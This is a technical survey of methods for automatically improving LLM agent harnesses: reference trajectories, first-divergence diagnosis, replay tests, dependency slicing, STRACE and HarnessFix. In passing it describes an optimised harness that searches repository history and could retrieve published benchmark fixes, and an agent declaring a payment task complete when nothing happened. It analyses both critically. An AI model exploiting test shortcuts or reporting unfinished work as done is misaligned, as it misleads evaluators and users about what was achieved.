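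Demonstrations are not always necessary. In Liar's Dice, a bidding game, an optimiser using only the agent's own runs raised the average reward from 0.392 to 0.800. A lost game involves only a few bids, so the optimiser can usually trace the loss to one of them. Recording experts makes more sense when a run is long and expensive and it is hard to judge individual choices from the result.

People recording trajectories may act on information the agent doesn't have. They might notice a colour on the screen that never appears in the agent's text. If the same expert recorded all three runs on a seed, the later runs could also reflect their memory of what the shop would offer.

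### The agent's own successes and failures

When an agent solves a task on one attempt and fails on another, its own runs provide a successful and a failed trajectory to compare. *ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has the agent attempt each training task three times. If the results are mixed, the optimiser compares the successful and failed trajectories. If all three attempts fail, it looks for an earlier success in a store of past runs, and uses only the failures if there is none. If all three succeed, it looks for ways to make the run better or more efficient.

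Two runs of the same task can differ in dozens of harmless ways, such as the order in which the agent opens two files. The optimiser therefore merges similar proposed changes, counts how many distinct tasks support each one, and prioritises the ten with the most support. It works on one of five parts of the harness at a time, such as the code that manages tools or the code that decides when a task is complete.

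How many tasks offer a direct comparison depends on the agent's success rate. If the agent solves a task with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of a mixed result in three attempts is

$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3=3p(1-p).$$

That is 75% when the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 14% when it succeeds one time in twenty. When Wu and colleagues tested the initial harness on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent solved 27 tasks on all three attempts, 25 on one or two and 37 on none. So only 25 of the 62 tasks with at least one failure (40%) also had a success to compare it with. These tasks were used for testing, not optimisation, but training tasks of similar difficulty would leave similar gaps. As the harness improves, the store of past runs fills some of these gaps, but the successes may come from an outdated version of the harness.

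Optimisation raised accuracy on these 89 tasks from 47.6% to 52.4%. When Wu and colleagues removed the comparison of successes and failures, accuracy still reached 50.6%. The difference between 52.4% and 50.6% is only five successes in 267 runs (140 against 135), which could easily be luck. This is much weaker evidence that references help than the 29-point drop at Huawei, although the tasks and models were different, so the numbers cannot be compared directly. Limited coverage may explain part of the contrast, as may the correct answers that the Huawei references revealed.

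A single successful trajectory can also be misleading. If the sales agent's query doesn't subtract refunds, it still returns the right total for a month that had none. The outcome signal is then 1, which gives the optimiser no indication that the query is wrong.

### Working without references or labels

Once an agent is in use, the correct answers to its tasks are often unknown. *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Retrospective Harness Optimization, which uses only records of past runs and the model's own judgement. The trajectories in this method are not references in the strict sense, because nobody has established that they reached the correct result.

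The method first uses a model to assess how difficult each past task was and why. It then selects ten hard tasks that differ from one another, and the agent attempts each three more times. The model checks these runs for mistakes, such as false assumptions or stopping too early, and for disagreements between them. The method uses disagreement in place of a failure label, because if three runs give mutually incompatible answers, at least two must be wrong.

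From this diagnosis, the optimiser writes three candidate harnesses, and the agent repeats the ten tasks with each. For every task $q$, the model compares the new trajectory $\tau_q^{(j)}$ from candidate $j$ with a trajectory $\tau_q^{(0)}$ from the old harness and returns a preference $r$ between −10 and 10, where a positive number favours the new one. The candidate's score is the average,

$$S_j=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{q} r\big(\tau_q^{(j)},\tau_q^{(0)}\big).$$

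The method adopts the candidate with the highest score, provided that the score is above zero.

Pan and colleagues applied one round of this to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. On 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long software-engineering problems, the pass rate rose from 59% to 78%. It rose from 71% to 76% on command-line tasks and from 29% to 37% on GAIA-2, a set of tasks in simulated environments that change while the agent works. Meta-Harness, which had access to correct grades, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro after one round and 80% after ten, but by then it had used about three times as many agent calls.

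Without disagreement between runs as a signal, the SWE-Bench Pro result fell to 56%, below the starting point. The choice of tasks also mattered, with ten random tasks leading to 64% and the ten hardest to 62%. Such large swings suggest that the outcome of a single round depends heavily on the few tasks it starts from.

The model's preference was less reliable for picking the best candidate. On SWE-Bench Pro, the chosen harness solved 78% of the held-out tasks, the worst candidate solved 73% and the average of all three was 79%, which implies that the remaining candidate solved about 85%. On the other two benchmarks, the chosen candidate scored two to three points above average. Since even the worst candidate on SWE-Bench Pro beat the original harness by 14 points, most of the gain there came from the diagnosis rather than the final choice.

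Consistent mistakes are harder to find with this method. If the model misreads a requirement in 90% of runs, all three attempts will share the misreading 73% of the time, and comparing them will not reveal it. The same model solves the tasks, diagnoses the runs and ranks the results, so it may then prefer a run that carefully solves the misread task. Checking each run against the task gives the model another chance to notice the mistake, but it is prone to the same misreading.

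The preference can also favour a shortcut. The highest-scoring harness for SWE-Bench Pro includes an instruction to search the repository's history and upstream commits for an existing fix. A human engineer might reasonably do the same, but each benchmark task starts from an earlier version of a public repository, so the search could turn up the published solution. A model comparing two trajectories is unlikely to penalise a correct patch. Pan and colleagues do not measure how much of the gain depends on this instruction.

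### Auditing a sample by hand

No automatic check described here establishes that a reference is one the agent could have followed unaided. A person can estimate how many are sound before an optimiser relies on them:

1. Count the tasks that have no reference. Then draw a random sample from the references of tasks that the current agent fails, because these are the ones the optimiser will read.
2. Hide the correct answer, along with any passage in which the agent mentions it, and read the trajectory one step at a time. Before looking at each action, note what the question and the results so far give the agent reason to do. A second reader should repeat part of the sample independently.
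3. Where a step looks unjustified, restart the agent just before it without the answer, ten times if the budget allows. If the agent sometimes takes the same step, the step is within its reach. If it never does, mark the step as dependent on the answer and look for the missing information that would justify it.
4. Repeat the reference's tool calls with the current harness. Generate a new reference if a tool has disappeared or now returns something materially different.
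5. Read some of the rejected attempts as well. An evaluation agent that is too strict will discard genuine paths and leave tasks without a reference for no good reason.

For a human demonstration, the second step should also include a check that the agent's observations contain whatever the person reacted to. For one of the agent's own successful runs, the reader should check the reasoning as well as the result.

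The Who&When annotators spent a little under half an hour on each failed log. At that pace, checking 50 references would take about 23 hours, plus time for reruns. If five of the 50 are false, the true share in the cache is probably between 4% and 21%. If none are, the share could still be nearly 6%. A sample of this size cannot show that a cache has no false references, but it would easily reveal a cache in which half are false, leaving time to correct the evaluation agent before the optimiser makes its first edit.

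## Comparing a failed run with a reference trajectory to find the error

When two runs of the same task end differently, the earliest difference between them is an obvious place to look for the error. Jiang and colleagues build their diagnosis on this idea. After each batch of training tasks, their optimiser works through the failed runs one at a time:

1. It looks up the question in the cache of reference trajectories.
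2. If the cache holds a reference, it analyses the failed trajectory and the reference together. If not, it analyses the failed trajectory alone.
3. It writes an error signal and adds it to a list for the batch.

The error signal has three parts, $(s, m, h)$. The severity $s$ ranks how bad the error was, the cause $m$ names its type, such as a missing argument or stopping too early, and the hint $h$ suggests a fix in plain language. When there is a reference, the optimiser also looks for the first divergence,

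$$t^*=\min\{\,t : a^-_t \text{ differs from } a^+_t\,\},$$

where $a^-_t$ and $a^+_t$ are the actions at step $t$ of the failed run and the reference. Its instructions are to treat this step as the root cause, because later differences probably follow from it. An agent that queries the wrong table will also get different results and give a different answer.

The algorithm contains no procedure for deciding when two actions differ, so the optimiser, a language model, makes that judgement itself. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly prompts a model to find the earliest decision at which a successful and a failed agent diverged. A model can ignore a difference in wording that a literal comparison would flag, but it can also pick the wrong step and explain its choice convincingly. Jiang and colleagues do not measure how often their optimiser finds the right step. The error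 signal also omits the step number, so anyone who wants to check a diagnosis later would have to record the number separately.

### Aligning the two runs

Suppose an agent has to find out how much data a mobile network carried between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March. The database has an hourly traffic table and a daily one, whose rows are all timestamped midnight. The agent can look up both in the schema, which lists the tables and their columns.

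| Step | Reference trajectory | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the schema | Reads the documentation |
| 2 | Chooses the hourly table | Reads the schema |
| 3 | Queries 14:00 and gets one row | Chooses the daily table |
| 4 | Answers | Queries 14:00 and gets an empty result |
| 5 | | Stops without an answer |

A program that matched the runs by step number would find a difference at step 1 and attribute the failure to reading the documentation. An optimiser might then instruct the agent to stop reading documentation, and the agent would still choose the wrong table. The fault is at step 3, so a useful error signal would be "high severity; wrong table; use the hourly table when the question names an hour".

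A stricter comparison would first align the runs, much as a program does when it compares two versions of a text file. Let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ steps of the reference with the first $j$ steps of the failed run. Then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{a step is missing from the failed run}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{the failed run has an extra step}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c(i,j) & \text{the two steps are paired,}\end{cases}$$

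with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. The cost $c(i,j)$ is 0 if the paired steps have the same effect and 1 if they do not. Matching the example by step number costs 5, because none of the pairs agree and one step is left over. Treating the documentation as an extra step costs 4, because the two schema readings then line up. The next pair is the choice of table.

However, the documentation is still the earliest difference, so the optimiser also needs a rule for which differences to ignore. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for software-engineering agents. It reduces every tool call to a type, such as reading or editing, and a target, such as a particular file, so two different commands that read the same file match. The comparison ignores the order of reading and searching, and treats the runs as diverging only at an unmatched action that changes what follows, such as an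 edit or a test.

Another option is to match runs by the situations the agent reaches instead of by its actions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed runs of web agents wherever they visit the same state, then compares what each agent did next. The failed agent may have taken a wrong branch, finished too early or carried on when it should have finished. In the database example, both agents know the schema when they choose a table, so it is fair to compare their choices. But the reference never reaches an empty result, so it cannot show what the agent should have done after getting one. An instruction to check the other tables before giving up might be a good edit, but nothing in this reference would suggest it.

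These rules depend on knowing what the tools do. The order of two reads usually doesn't matter, but reading an account balance before a transfer differs from reading it afterwards. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026), which merges equivalent steps from many runs, relies on experts to specify which calls are interchangeable because this is hard to automate. Even an extra read can cause a failure. If the documentation read in step 1 were out of date and recommended the daily table, the error would begin at that step.

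### When the first divergence is not the root cause

Something that a failed run shares with the reference run may still need repair. The argument for locating the error at the first divergence is that whatever the two runs share cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But both agents may have read a schema that describes the tables badly, and the reference agent may have chosen correctly because it had seen the answer. The description would then be the best thing to edit.

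The first divergence can also be harmless, because there is often more than one valid route to an answer. An agent could, for instance, add up the individual connections between 14:00 and 15:00 instead of opening the hourly table. If it then made an arithmetic error, the first divergence would be its choice of table, but the mistake would be in the sum. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones for older adults, merges several demonstrations into a graph instead of relying on a single correct path. An action is valid if it matches any available move from the current screen.

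An agent may also make a real mistake and then recover from it, so *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one Who&When log, the annotators had labelled a mistake that the coordinating agent got past by handing the work from the browsing agent to the file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, after a hallucination about a file. Such mistakes are common in long runs. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, annotators marked 295 failures, an average of almost seven per run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) checks whether the agent later repaired an error and whether the error lies on the path to the final failure. Retrying the same query does not count as a repair.

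Sometimes the decisive error comes after a harmless difference, as in the database example. Guo and colleagues warn that the first divergence is not necessarily the most relevant behaviour, and they treat it as one of three places to look. The other two are information in the successful solution that might have helped the failed run, and what the successful agent read or checked before its first edit. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which also locates failures in agent runs, found several plausible failure points in some trajectories, so a method that must name one step will sometimes discard a reasonable answer.

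A related problem arises in training a model's weights. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use guidance from successful runs of a task to judge the actions in other runs of that task. They first check each piece of guidance against the history of the run being judged, because advice that suited one run may not apply to another. A harness optimiser could make the same check before it copies a step from a reference trajectory.

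Comparing two successful runs of the same task would be an easy way to test how useful the first divergence is for finding an error. The two runs will usually diverge somewhere, even though neither failed. If successful runs diverge from each other as early as failed runs diverge from successful ones, the position of the first divergence is little help in finding the error.

### Re-running from a corrected step

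The optimiser can test directly whether a step caused a failure by changing that step and seeing what happens. It restores the environment to its state just before the suspected step, substitutes a corrected action, which can come from the reference, and lets the agent continue alone. In the database example, the optimiser would restart the failed run at step 3 and choose the hourly table.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this procedure to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement tool call. The score is the fraction of several replays in which the agent completes the task. The model cannot send the agent instructions, and the replay drops free-text fields, such as a stated reason, that could carry hints.

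One successful replay proves little, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. The corrected action needs a comparison with the original action, restarted from the same point. With $h_t$ again standing for everything the agent has seen before step $t$, the effect of replacing action $a_t$ with $a'_t$ is

$$\Delta_t=P(\text{success}\mid h_t,a'_t)-P(\text{success}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), ReplayRCA includes this kind of control and calls the repeated original action a placebo.

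Suppose the agent chooses the hourly table 40% of the time after reading the schema, whether or not it has read the documentation. It succeeds in 90% of runs with the hourly table and 5% with the daily one, since it occasionally tries another table after an empty result. Replacing step 1 gives the agent a new chance to choose the right table, so the replay succeeds with probability

$$0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.05=39\%.$$

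Runs succeed 39% of the time whether step 1 is replaced or the original is replayed, so replacing it has no effect. Without the replay as a control, an optimiser could easily conclude that reading the documentation had caused the failure. If the documentation were misleading, comparison with the control would show an effect at step 1. At step 3, the two actions succeed 90% and 5% of the time, an effect of 85 percentage points.

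*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) must also account for the fresh chances the agent gets when it is run forward. At the suspected step, it samples a new action from the agent's usual behaviour instead of inserting a correction, then measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The method has passed tests on artificial examples with known causes, which are simpler than real failures.

Each comparison needs repeated replays, so this method takes a lot of computation. With ten replays of each action at step 3, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 12 points, which is small compared with an effect of 85 points. If the success rates were 60% and 40%, the optimiser would need about 48 replays of each action for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing three suspected steps in each of 16 failed runs, with ten replays of both actions, would take 960 partial runs, far more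 than the 120 full runs that Jiang and colleagues allow for testing an edit. The optimiser could reduce this by replaying one typical failure for each suspected cause. Four causes would then take 80 partial runs, if it tested one step for each.

Some methods use less compute by predicting the result of a changed step instead of re-running the agent. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step, traces the consequences and searches for the smallest correction that turns the failure into a success. It found validated repairs for 42.7% of failed runs, but a repair can be validated by either re-running the agent or predicting the outcome. A prediction is weaker evidence than a re-run because it relies on another judgement about what the agent would have done.

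Replays also require an accurate copy of the original situation. If someone has added rows to the database since the failed run, the corrected query may succeed or fail because of those rows. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examines randomness and hidden state in AppWorld, and treats checking the reconstruction's accuracy as a step that comes before any analysis of causes. Actions such as sending an email or making a payment should be replayed only in a simulated environment.

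### What the ablation supports

Jiang and colleagues did not test their diagnoses by replay. Their evidence comes from an ablation, which removes one part of a system and measures how much performance drops. They ran it only on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, the in-house telecoms questions, with the Qwen model. The table compares the results with those of the other optimisers on the same data and model.

| Version | Accuracy |
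|---|---:|
| Full method | 86.9% |
| Without the quality gate | 80.1% |
| Without grouping errors by cause | 68.6% |
| GEPA | 65.3% |
| SkillOpt | 61.9% |
| ACE | 59.3% |
| Without references | 57.8% |
| Initial harness | 43.4% |

Without reference trajectories, Jiang and colleagues' optimiser still improves on the initial harness by 14.4 points but scores lower than all three competitors. Each competitor edits only one part of the harness, whereas the optimiser can edit every part. Being able to edit more components therefore did not make up for a poorer diagnosis here.

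References were not enough by themselves either, since accuracy with references but no grouping of errors was only 3.3 points above GEPA's. The losses from the three removals add up to 54.2 points, more than the full method's gain of 43.5, so the parts must depend on one another. References therefore can't be credited with a fixed 29 points of the improvement.

The drop from 86.9% to 57.8% is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions, because even with only 100 questions it would be almost five standard errors. At that size, the 7.5-point shortfall against GEPA would be only about one standard error, so that ranking is much less certain. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated optimisation runs, so the variation from the search itself is unknown.

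The result may also depend heavily on the model. GEPA was the strongest competitor on this dataset with Qwen, at 65.3%, but the weakest with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 57.6%. The Qwen model had received extra training on telecoms, so it may have made better use of references than a general model would.

The choice of dataset matters even more, because the full method had by far its largest lead on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, more than 20 points over the best competitor with either model. Its lead on the other four datasets ranged from 0.7 to 2.9 points. References might still contribute a lot on those four, but the published results do not show it. An ablation on SpreadsheetBench or SearchQA would be more informative than another one on CloudCoreNetwork-QA.

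The experiment also doesn't test the first-divergence rule separately, because removing the reference removes both the successful example and the instruction to prioritise the first divergence. Keeping the reference but dropping that instruction would show whether the rule helps. The optimiser might do just as well by choosing whichever difference between the two runs seems most important.

### Checking a run against rules

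Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, needs no successful run to compare against. It generates constraints that a correct run should satisfy, using the tools' specifications, any written policy and the steps so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and an assertion that code or a language model checks. In one example, a shop's agent called a product tool and reported 11 available T-shirt options. AgentRx recounted the options in the tool's output and found that the agent's number was wrong. After the checks, a language model reads the list of violations and picks the first one that can explain the failure.

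In the database example, a constraint might require the agent to use a table that can answer a question about a single hour. The failed run would violate it at step 3, and the documentation would not matter. But a model that does not realise the daily table lacks hourly figures is unlikely to write this constraint, whereas a reference trajectory would show the correct table.

The benchmark has 170 failed runs in four groups. Three groups come from τ-bench (customer service for a simulated shop), Flash (a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services) and Magentic-One, and the fourth mixes logs from earlier benchmarks. The table shows how often GPT-5 identified the exact step of the error, first as a judge given only the run and the list of failure types, then with the best version of AgentRx.

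| Source of failed runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed earlier logs | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, measured against an adapted Who&When method. The gains over the judge alone are smaller. They also come from choosing the best version of AgentRx for each group, so a user who had to choose in advance could expect less. On Flash, the best version used only a checklist of questions about each type of failure, without the constraint violations. When AgentRx writes its constraints in one pass, a diagnosis costs about 18 cents, which is more than the 5 cents for the judge alone but far less than dozens of replays.

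A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx focused instead on a content filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the real error. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by tracing dependencies backwards from the visible failure, also without a reference trajectory.

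### Comparing many runs

A single reference may contain accidents, but many runs of the same task can show which differences keep coming up. Spectrum-based attribution borrows this idea from software debugging, where code that runs mostly in failed tests is suspicious. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, repeat a failed task 20 times. A language model turns each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups entries that mean the same thing. The method then scores every step of the original failure, starting from a standard debugging formula:

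$$S=\frac12\left(\frac{f}{F}+\frac{f}{f+s}\right).$$

Here $F$ is the number of failed runs, $f$ is the number of failed runs that contain the step, and $s$ is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose the database agent fails 13 of 21 runs, including the original. It chooses the daily table in 12 of the failures and one of the successes, so that step scores 0.92. It reads the documentation in six failures and four successes, so that step scores 0.53. The formula correctly ranks the table above the documentation. However, the agent reads the schema in every run, and this harmless step still scores 0.79.

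Ge and colleagues multiply the score by further factors, which raised step accuracy on Who&When from 21.2% to 29.35%. One of these factors favours steps that an agent takes in most of its runs. Applying that factor alone in this example raises the schema's score to 1.62 and the daily table's to only 1.49, so the method would identify the schema, a routine step, as the error. Frequency also cannot distinguish a cause from a consequence that always accompanies it, such as the empty result after the daily table.

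In 2025 the method clearly outperformed GPT-4o, particularly on the long Magentic-One logs, where it named the right step in 41.4% of cases. It now looks less attractive, because the best of the 2026 models that Zheng and colleagues tested comes close to that figure just by reading the log. On the short logs, all five models score roughly twice the 23.8% that Ge and colleagues' method reached. The method is also slow, taking 105 minutes per diagnosis on average, nearly all of it spent producing and parsing the runs. *TrajAudit* (2026) adds that the method ignores the agent's written reasoning, which often contains the best clue to a coding agent's mistake.

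Successful runs can also be merged into a model of what every correct run must do. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) combines two to ten successful runs into a graph and keeps the states that every path to the end passes through. A new run passes if it contains these essential states in order and ends correctly, and extra steps are allowed. For example, if only some successful database runs begin by reading the documentation, that step is optional. If all of them use the hourly table, that step is essential, and the first essential state missing from the failed run correctly identifies the error.

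The quality of the model depends on its examples. An optional step that occurs in 70% of successful runs has a 34% chance of appearing in all of three examples, which would make it look essential. With ten examples, the chance is about 3%. But a wider range of examples can also remove useful detail. If one successful agent adds up individual connections instead of using the hourly table, the table is no longer essential, and the model can't show which table the failed agent should have chosen.

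Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 25 runs of an agent operating a code editor, and it correctly classified every run as passing or failing. It was much weaker at finding the source of a failure, identifying eight of 11 software bugs but only one of the agent's three mistakes. The agent's mistakes are the ones a harness optimiser needs to find. All the bugs came from one artificial setup in which the researchers had removed an extension, so even the good results need to be confirmed in other setups.

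Guo and colleagues go a step further and test whether a difference found in one pair of runs predicts success in others. They turn each candidate rule into a small program that checks whether a run follows it, such as whether the agent ran the failing test before its first edit. For each programming issue $j$, they compare the success rate $p_j$ of the $m_j$ runs that follow the rule with the success rate $q_j$ of the $k_j$ runs that do not. The rule's gain is a weighted average of the differences,

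$$G=\frac{\sum_j v_j\,(p_j-q_j)}{\sum_j v_j}\quad\text{with weights}\quad v_j=\frac{m_j k_j}{m_j+k_j}.$$

If eight of 12 runs on an issue follow the rule and six of those eight succeed, but only one of the other four does, the success rates are 75% and 25%, and the issue contributes a difference of 50 percentage points. Comparing runs within each issue prevents a rule from looking useful only because agents follow it on easy issues. The calculation also leaves out the pairs of runs that suggested the rule, because they would otherwise be counted twice as evidence for it.

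The comparison does not control for the model, however, because the 12 runs on each issue come from 12 different models. A stronger model may run tests first and also solve more issues for unrelated reasons. The test on new repositories is therefore more convincing than the gains. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, an agent's solve rate was 10.3 percentage points higher with the learned rules than without them.

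## Tracing errors to the prompt, tool or code behind them

In the mobile-network example, the agent went wrong at step 3, where it chose the daily table. Even after that step has been identified, the optimiser still has to choose a file to edit. The prompt may not mention that there are two traffic tables, the schema tool may list the columns without explaining how the rows are dated, or the control code may have dropped the part of the schema that describes the hourly table.

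The quickest way to find which part of a harness caused an error is to ask a language model. *Co-Harness* (2026) gives a model the failed trajectory and the harness configuration. In a single answer, the model picks one of six causes, such as an ambiguous prompt or a missing skill, names the part of the harness involved and suggests an edit. However, a model can mistake the place where an error becomes visible for its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) used a model to read whole runs and name the step that caused each error. This mistake accounted for 47.4% of the model's 173 wrong answers.

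### Following dependencies backwards

A dependency graph shows which steps relied on which others. An arrow from step $i$ to step $j$ means either that step $j$ used something step $i$ produced (a data dependency) or that step $i$ decided whether step $j$ would run (a control dependency). Backward slicing, an old technique in software debugging, starts from the step $m$ where the error is visible and keeps only the steps connected to it by a chain of arrows:

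$$C(m)=\{m\}\cup\{\,i : i\to\cdots\to m\,\}.$$

In the backup example, the tool at step 6 ran the command that the agent prepared at step 4. That command contained the file name chosen at step 2, and the review at step 5 allowed it to run. The slice keeps all of these steps and omits the file size from step 3, because nothing used it. The slice is shorter than the full run, but it still contains the planner, the reviewer and the deletion tool, so a model has to read the remaining steps and judge which one went wrong.

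Systems find the arrows in different ways. STRACE, built by Chang and colleagues, infers them from the agent's source code. *DeFA* (2026) needs only the log. A model works out rules for pairing messages, such as a tool request with its result. A simple program applies those rules to the whole log, and the model then adds links based on meaning. *CausalFlow* records dependencies while the agent runs.

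However, *CausalFlow* also models each step as depending on every step before it. This fairly describes an ordinary agent loop, where the model receives the whole conversation each time, so slicing such a run would remove almost nothing. Slicing is more useful when components pass each other a few well-defined items, such as a plan or a file.

### How STRACE finds the component to edit

STRACE starts by having a model read the agent's code, prompts and configuration. The model lists the components that make decisions, carry out actions or store shared information, then describes the dependencies between them in plain text, with brief evidence for each. Chang and colleagues gave the same repository to five models and, according to an expert review, all five found the core dependencies. The weakest model also added about 10% spurious dependencies.

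The optimiser next chooses which failures to read. A program it wrote goes through all the runs, calculates how often the task failed when each component failed, and looks for loops. On IronKV, one of the software projects in the tests, the program summarised 94 runs, 47 of which failed. A component that repairs postconditions (statements about what must be true when a function finishes) failed in 251 of its 366 calls and appeared in every failed run. In one run, it failed 20 times in a row. The optimiser selects at most five such components and at most five runs for each, preferring runs that failed in different ways.

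STRACE then slices each chosen run. The agent in these tests proves that Rust programs are correct. A router chooses a type of repair, a specialised component writes the patch, and the system accepts or rejects it. Only accepted patches change the program, so the slice keeps those patches, the routing decisions behind them and the first of each series of repeated failures. A model reads the slice and names the component at fault.

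Finally, the optimiser groups the slices by component and writes general rules into each component's prompt. Under one rule, the agent switches to another type of repair after two or three rejections. The slices leave out those repeated rejections, so the evidence for this rule has to come from the earlier statistics on loops.

STRACE edits only prompts. In the mobile-network example, it could add an instruction to use the hourly table for questions about a single hour, but it could not repair control code that drops half of the schema.

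### Results and ablations for STRACE

Chang and colleagues tested STRACE on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) and VeruSAGE-Bench (the Rust proofs). The HotpotQA test set had 300 questions. They do not state the size of the other two test sets, but the reported percentages fit 139 WebArena tasks and 106 VeruSAGE tasks.

| Method | HotpotQA | WebArena | VeruSAGE-Bench |
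|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial prompts | 37.0% | 10.8% | 42.5% |
| TextGrad | 62.0% | 17.3% | not run |
| GEPA | 64.4% | 16.5% | 47.2% |
| STRACE | 68.5% | 23.7% | 58.5% |

At those sizes, STRACE solved 12 more Rust tasks and ten more web tasks than GEPA. Each lead is about one and a half standard errors if the two methods' results are treated as independent, so the ranking is plausible but uncertain. STRACE's gains over the initial prompts, 17 Rust tasks and 18 web tasks, are more convincing. Seven of those 18 came from just 22 tasks on a copy of Reddit.

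The WebArena result cannot show that STRACE picks the right component, because that agent has only one prompt to edit. The improvement must come from choosing more useful failures to read or writing better rules. The Rust agent has 16 editable components, so it is a much better test of whether STRACE picks the right one.

For the Rust agent, the optimiser selected 25 failures and attributed 12 of them to a component upstream of the one where the failure showed. Chang and colleagues see this as confirmation that a failure can show in a component that didn't cause it. But their instructions encourage this result by telling the model to blame the router unless it can show that the component the router chose was at fault, and to repeat the analysis if every cause turns out to be a component already on the list. Without independent labels for the 25 runs, nobody can tell how many of the 12 attributions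 were correct.

The ablation is also hard to interpret. Its success rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with testing on 50 tasks, the number Chang and colleagues used in a related experiment.

| Version | Success rate | Cost of optimisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full STRACE | 56% | $2.96 |
| No dependency graph | 48% | $5.10 |
| No selection of failures | 46% | $8.45 |
| No slicing, only the failing component's context | 54% | $2.88 |
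| No slicing, whole trajectories | 54% | $5.93 |

On 50 tasks, slicing accounts for one extra success, the graph for four and the selection of failures for five. When Chang and colleagues deliberately damaged the graph by adding 10% random arrows, the success rate rose to 62%, three tasks above the intact graph. Random arrows are unlikely to help, so that difference is probably noise, and slicing's one extra success certainly could be too. Slicing more clearly reduces cost, to half that of reading whole trajectories, but reading only the failing component's context costs just as little and did almost as well.

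### Linking steps to files with HarnessFix

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which can edit code and tools as well as prompts. HarnessFix first converts a run into a structured record. For each step, the record holds the full request and response, the step's role, whether it succeeded, and any effects outside the conversation, such as a new file or a changed database row. Data-flow links show where the information in a request came from, and control-flow links show why the harness moved from one step to the next.

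The record also contains implementation anchors, which connect this behaviour to the files that produced it. An anchor might point to a range of lines in a program, a prompt template or a tool specification, and it includes the evidence for the connection. A model finds the anchors by reading the run and the harness together, using clues such as tool names.

HarnessFix assigns each anchored step to one or more of seven layers of the harness: the execution environment, the tool interface, context and memory, lifecycle (the order of steps and when to stop), observability (what the logs record), verification, and governance (permissions and approvals).

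An AppWorld task shows how these parts work together. The agent has to request a payment of $54 for some Amazon purchases through Venmo, a payment app:

1. At step 3, the agent reads the documentation for payment requests, which lists the receiver's email address as a required field.
2. At step 4, it sends a request with the amount and a description but no email address. The harness catches the resulting error and marks the step as successful.
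3. Step 5 also returns success, although no payment request exists.
4. At step 6, the harness treats that success as progress and lets the agent declare the task complete.

The data-flow link from step 3 to step 4 shows that the email address was missing. The control-flow link from step 5 to step 6 shows a second fault: the harness accepted a success mark without checking that anything had changed. HarnessFix assigns the failure to the lifecycle, verification and observability layers.

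Because a diagnosis of one run is not enough to base an edit on, HarnessFix compares diagnoses that share a layer and merges those with the same underlying cause into a flaw record. The record for this example reads "completion accepted without artifact/state effect" and includes the shared cause, the layers involved and representative diagnoses.

HarnessFix then chooses from a fixed list of repair operators, or types of repair suited to each layer. Here it chooses operators that check for an effect before the agent finishes and log API errors and changes of state. A repair specification turns these into requirements for this harness. The optimiser may edit the agent's core program and the code that records results, but not the task data, test labels or public APIs. The new code must show the agent the API error and require evidence of an effect, such as a payment request in the database,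 before the agent can finish.

This repair gives the agent the error message and another chance to supply the missing email address itself, so it should also help when a different field is missing. Adding "always include the receiver's email" to the prompt would fix this task and few others. The guard could wrongly block tasks that only require answering a question, because they change nothing in the database, so the harness must still let the agent finish them.

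Before accepting a patch, HarnessFix checks that it stays within the specification and has no basic coding errors. It then runs the patched harness on validation tasks to test whether the flaw occurs less often and whether other tasks have started to fail. It stores the result either way, so later rounds can reuse successful repairs and avoid failed ones.

### How much HarnessFix gained, and from which parts

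Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for both the agent and the optimiser in their main comparison. The benchmarks were GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), AppWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified (command-line tasks). The table gives the mean success rate over three runs.

| Version | GAIA (60 tasks) | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | AppWorld (90 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (34 tasks) |
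|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| Full HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |
| Prompt edits only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| No repair operators | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
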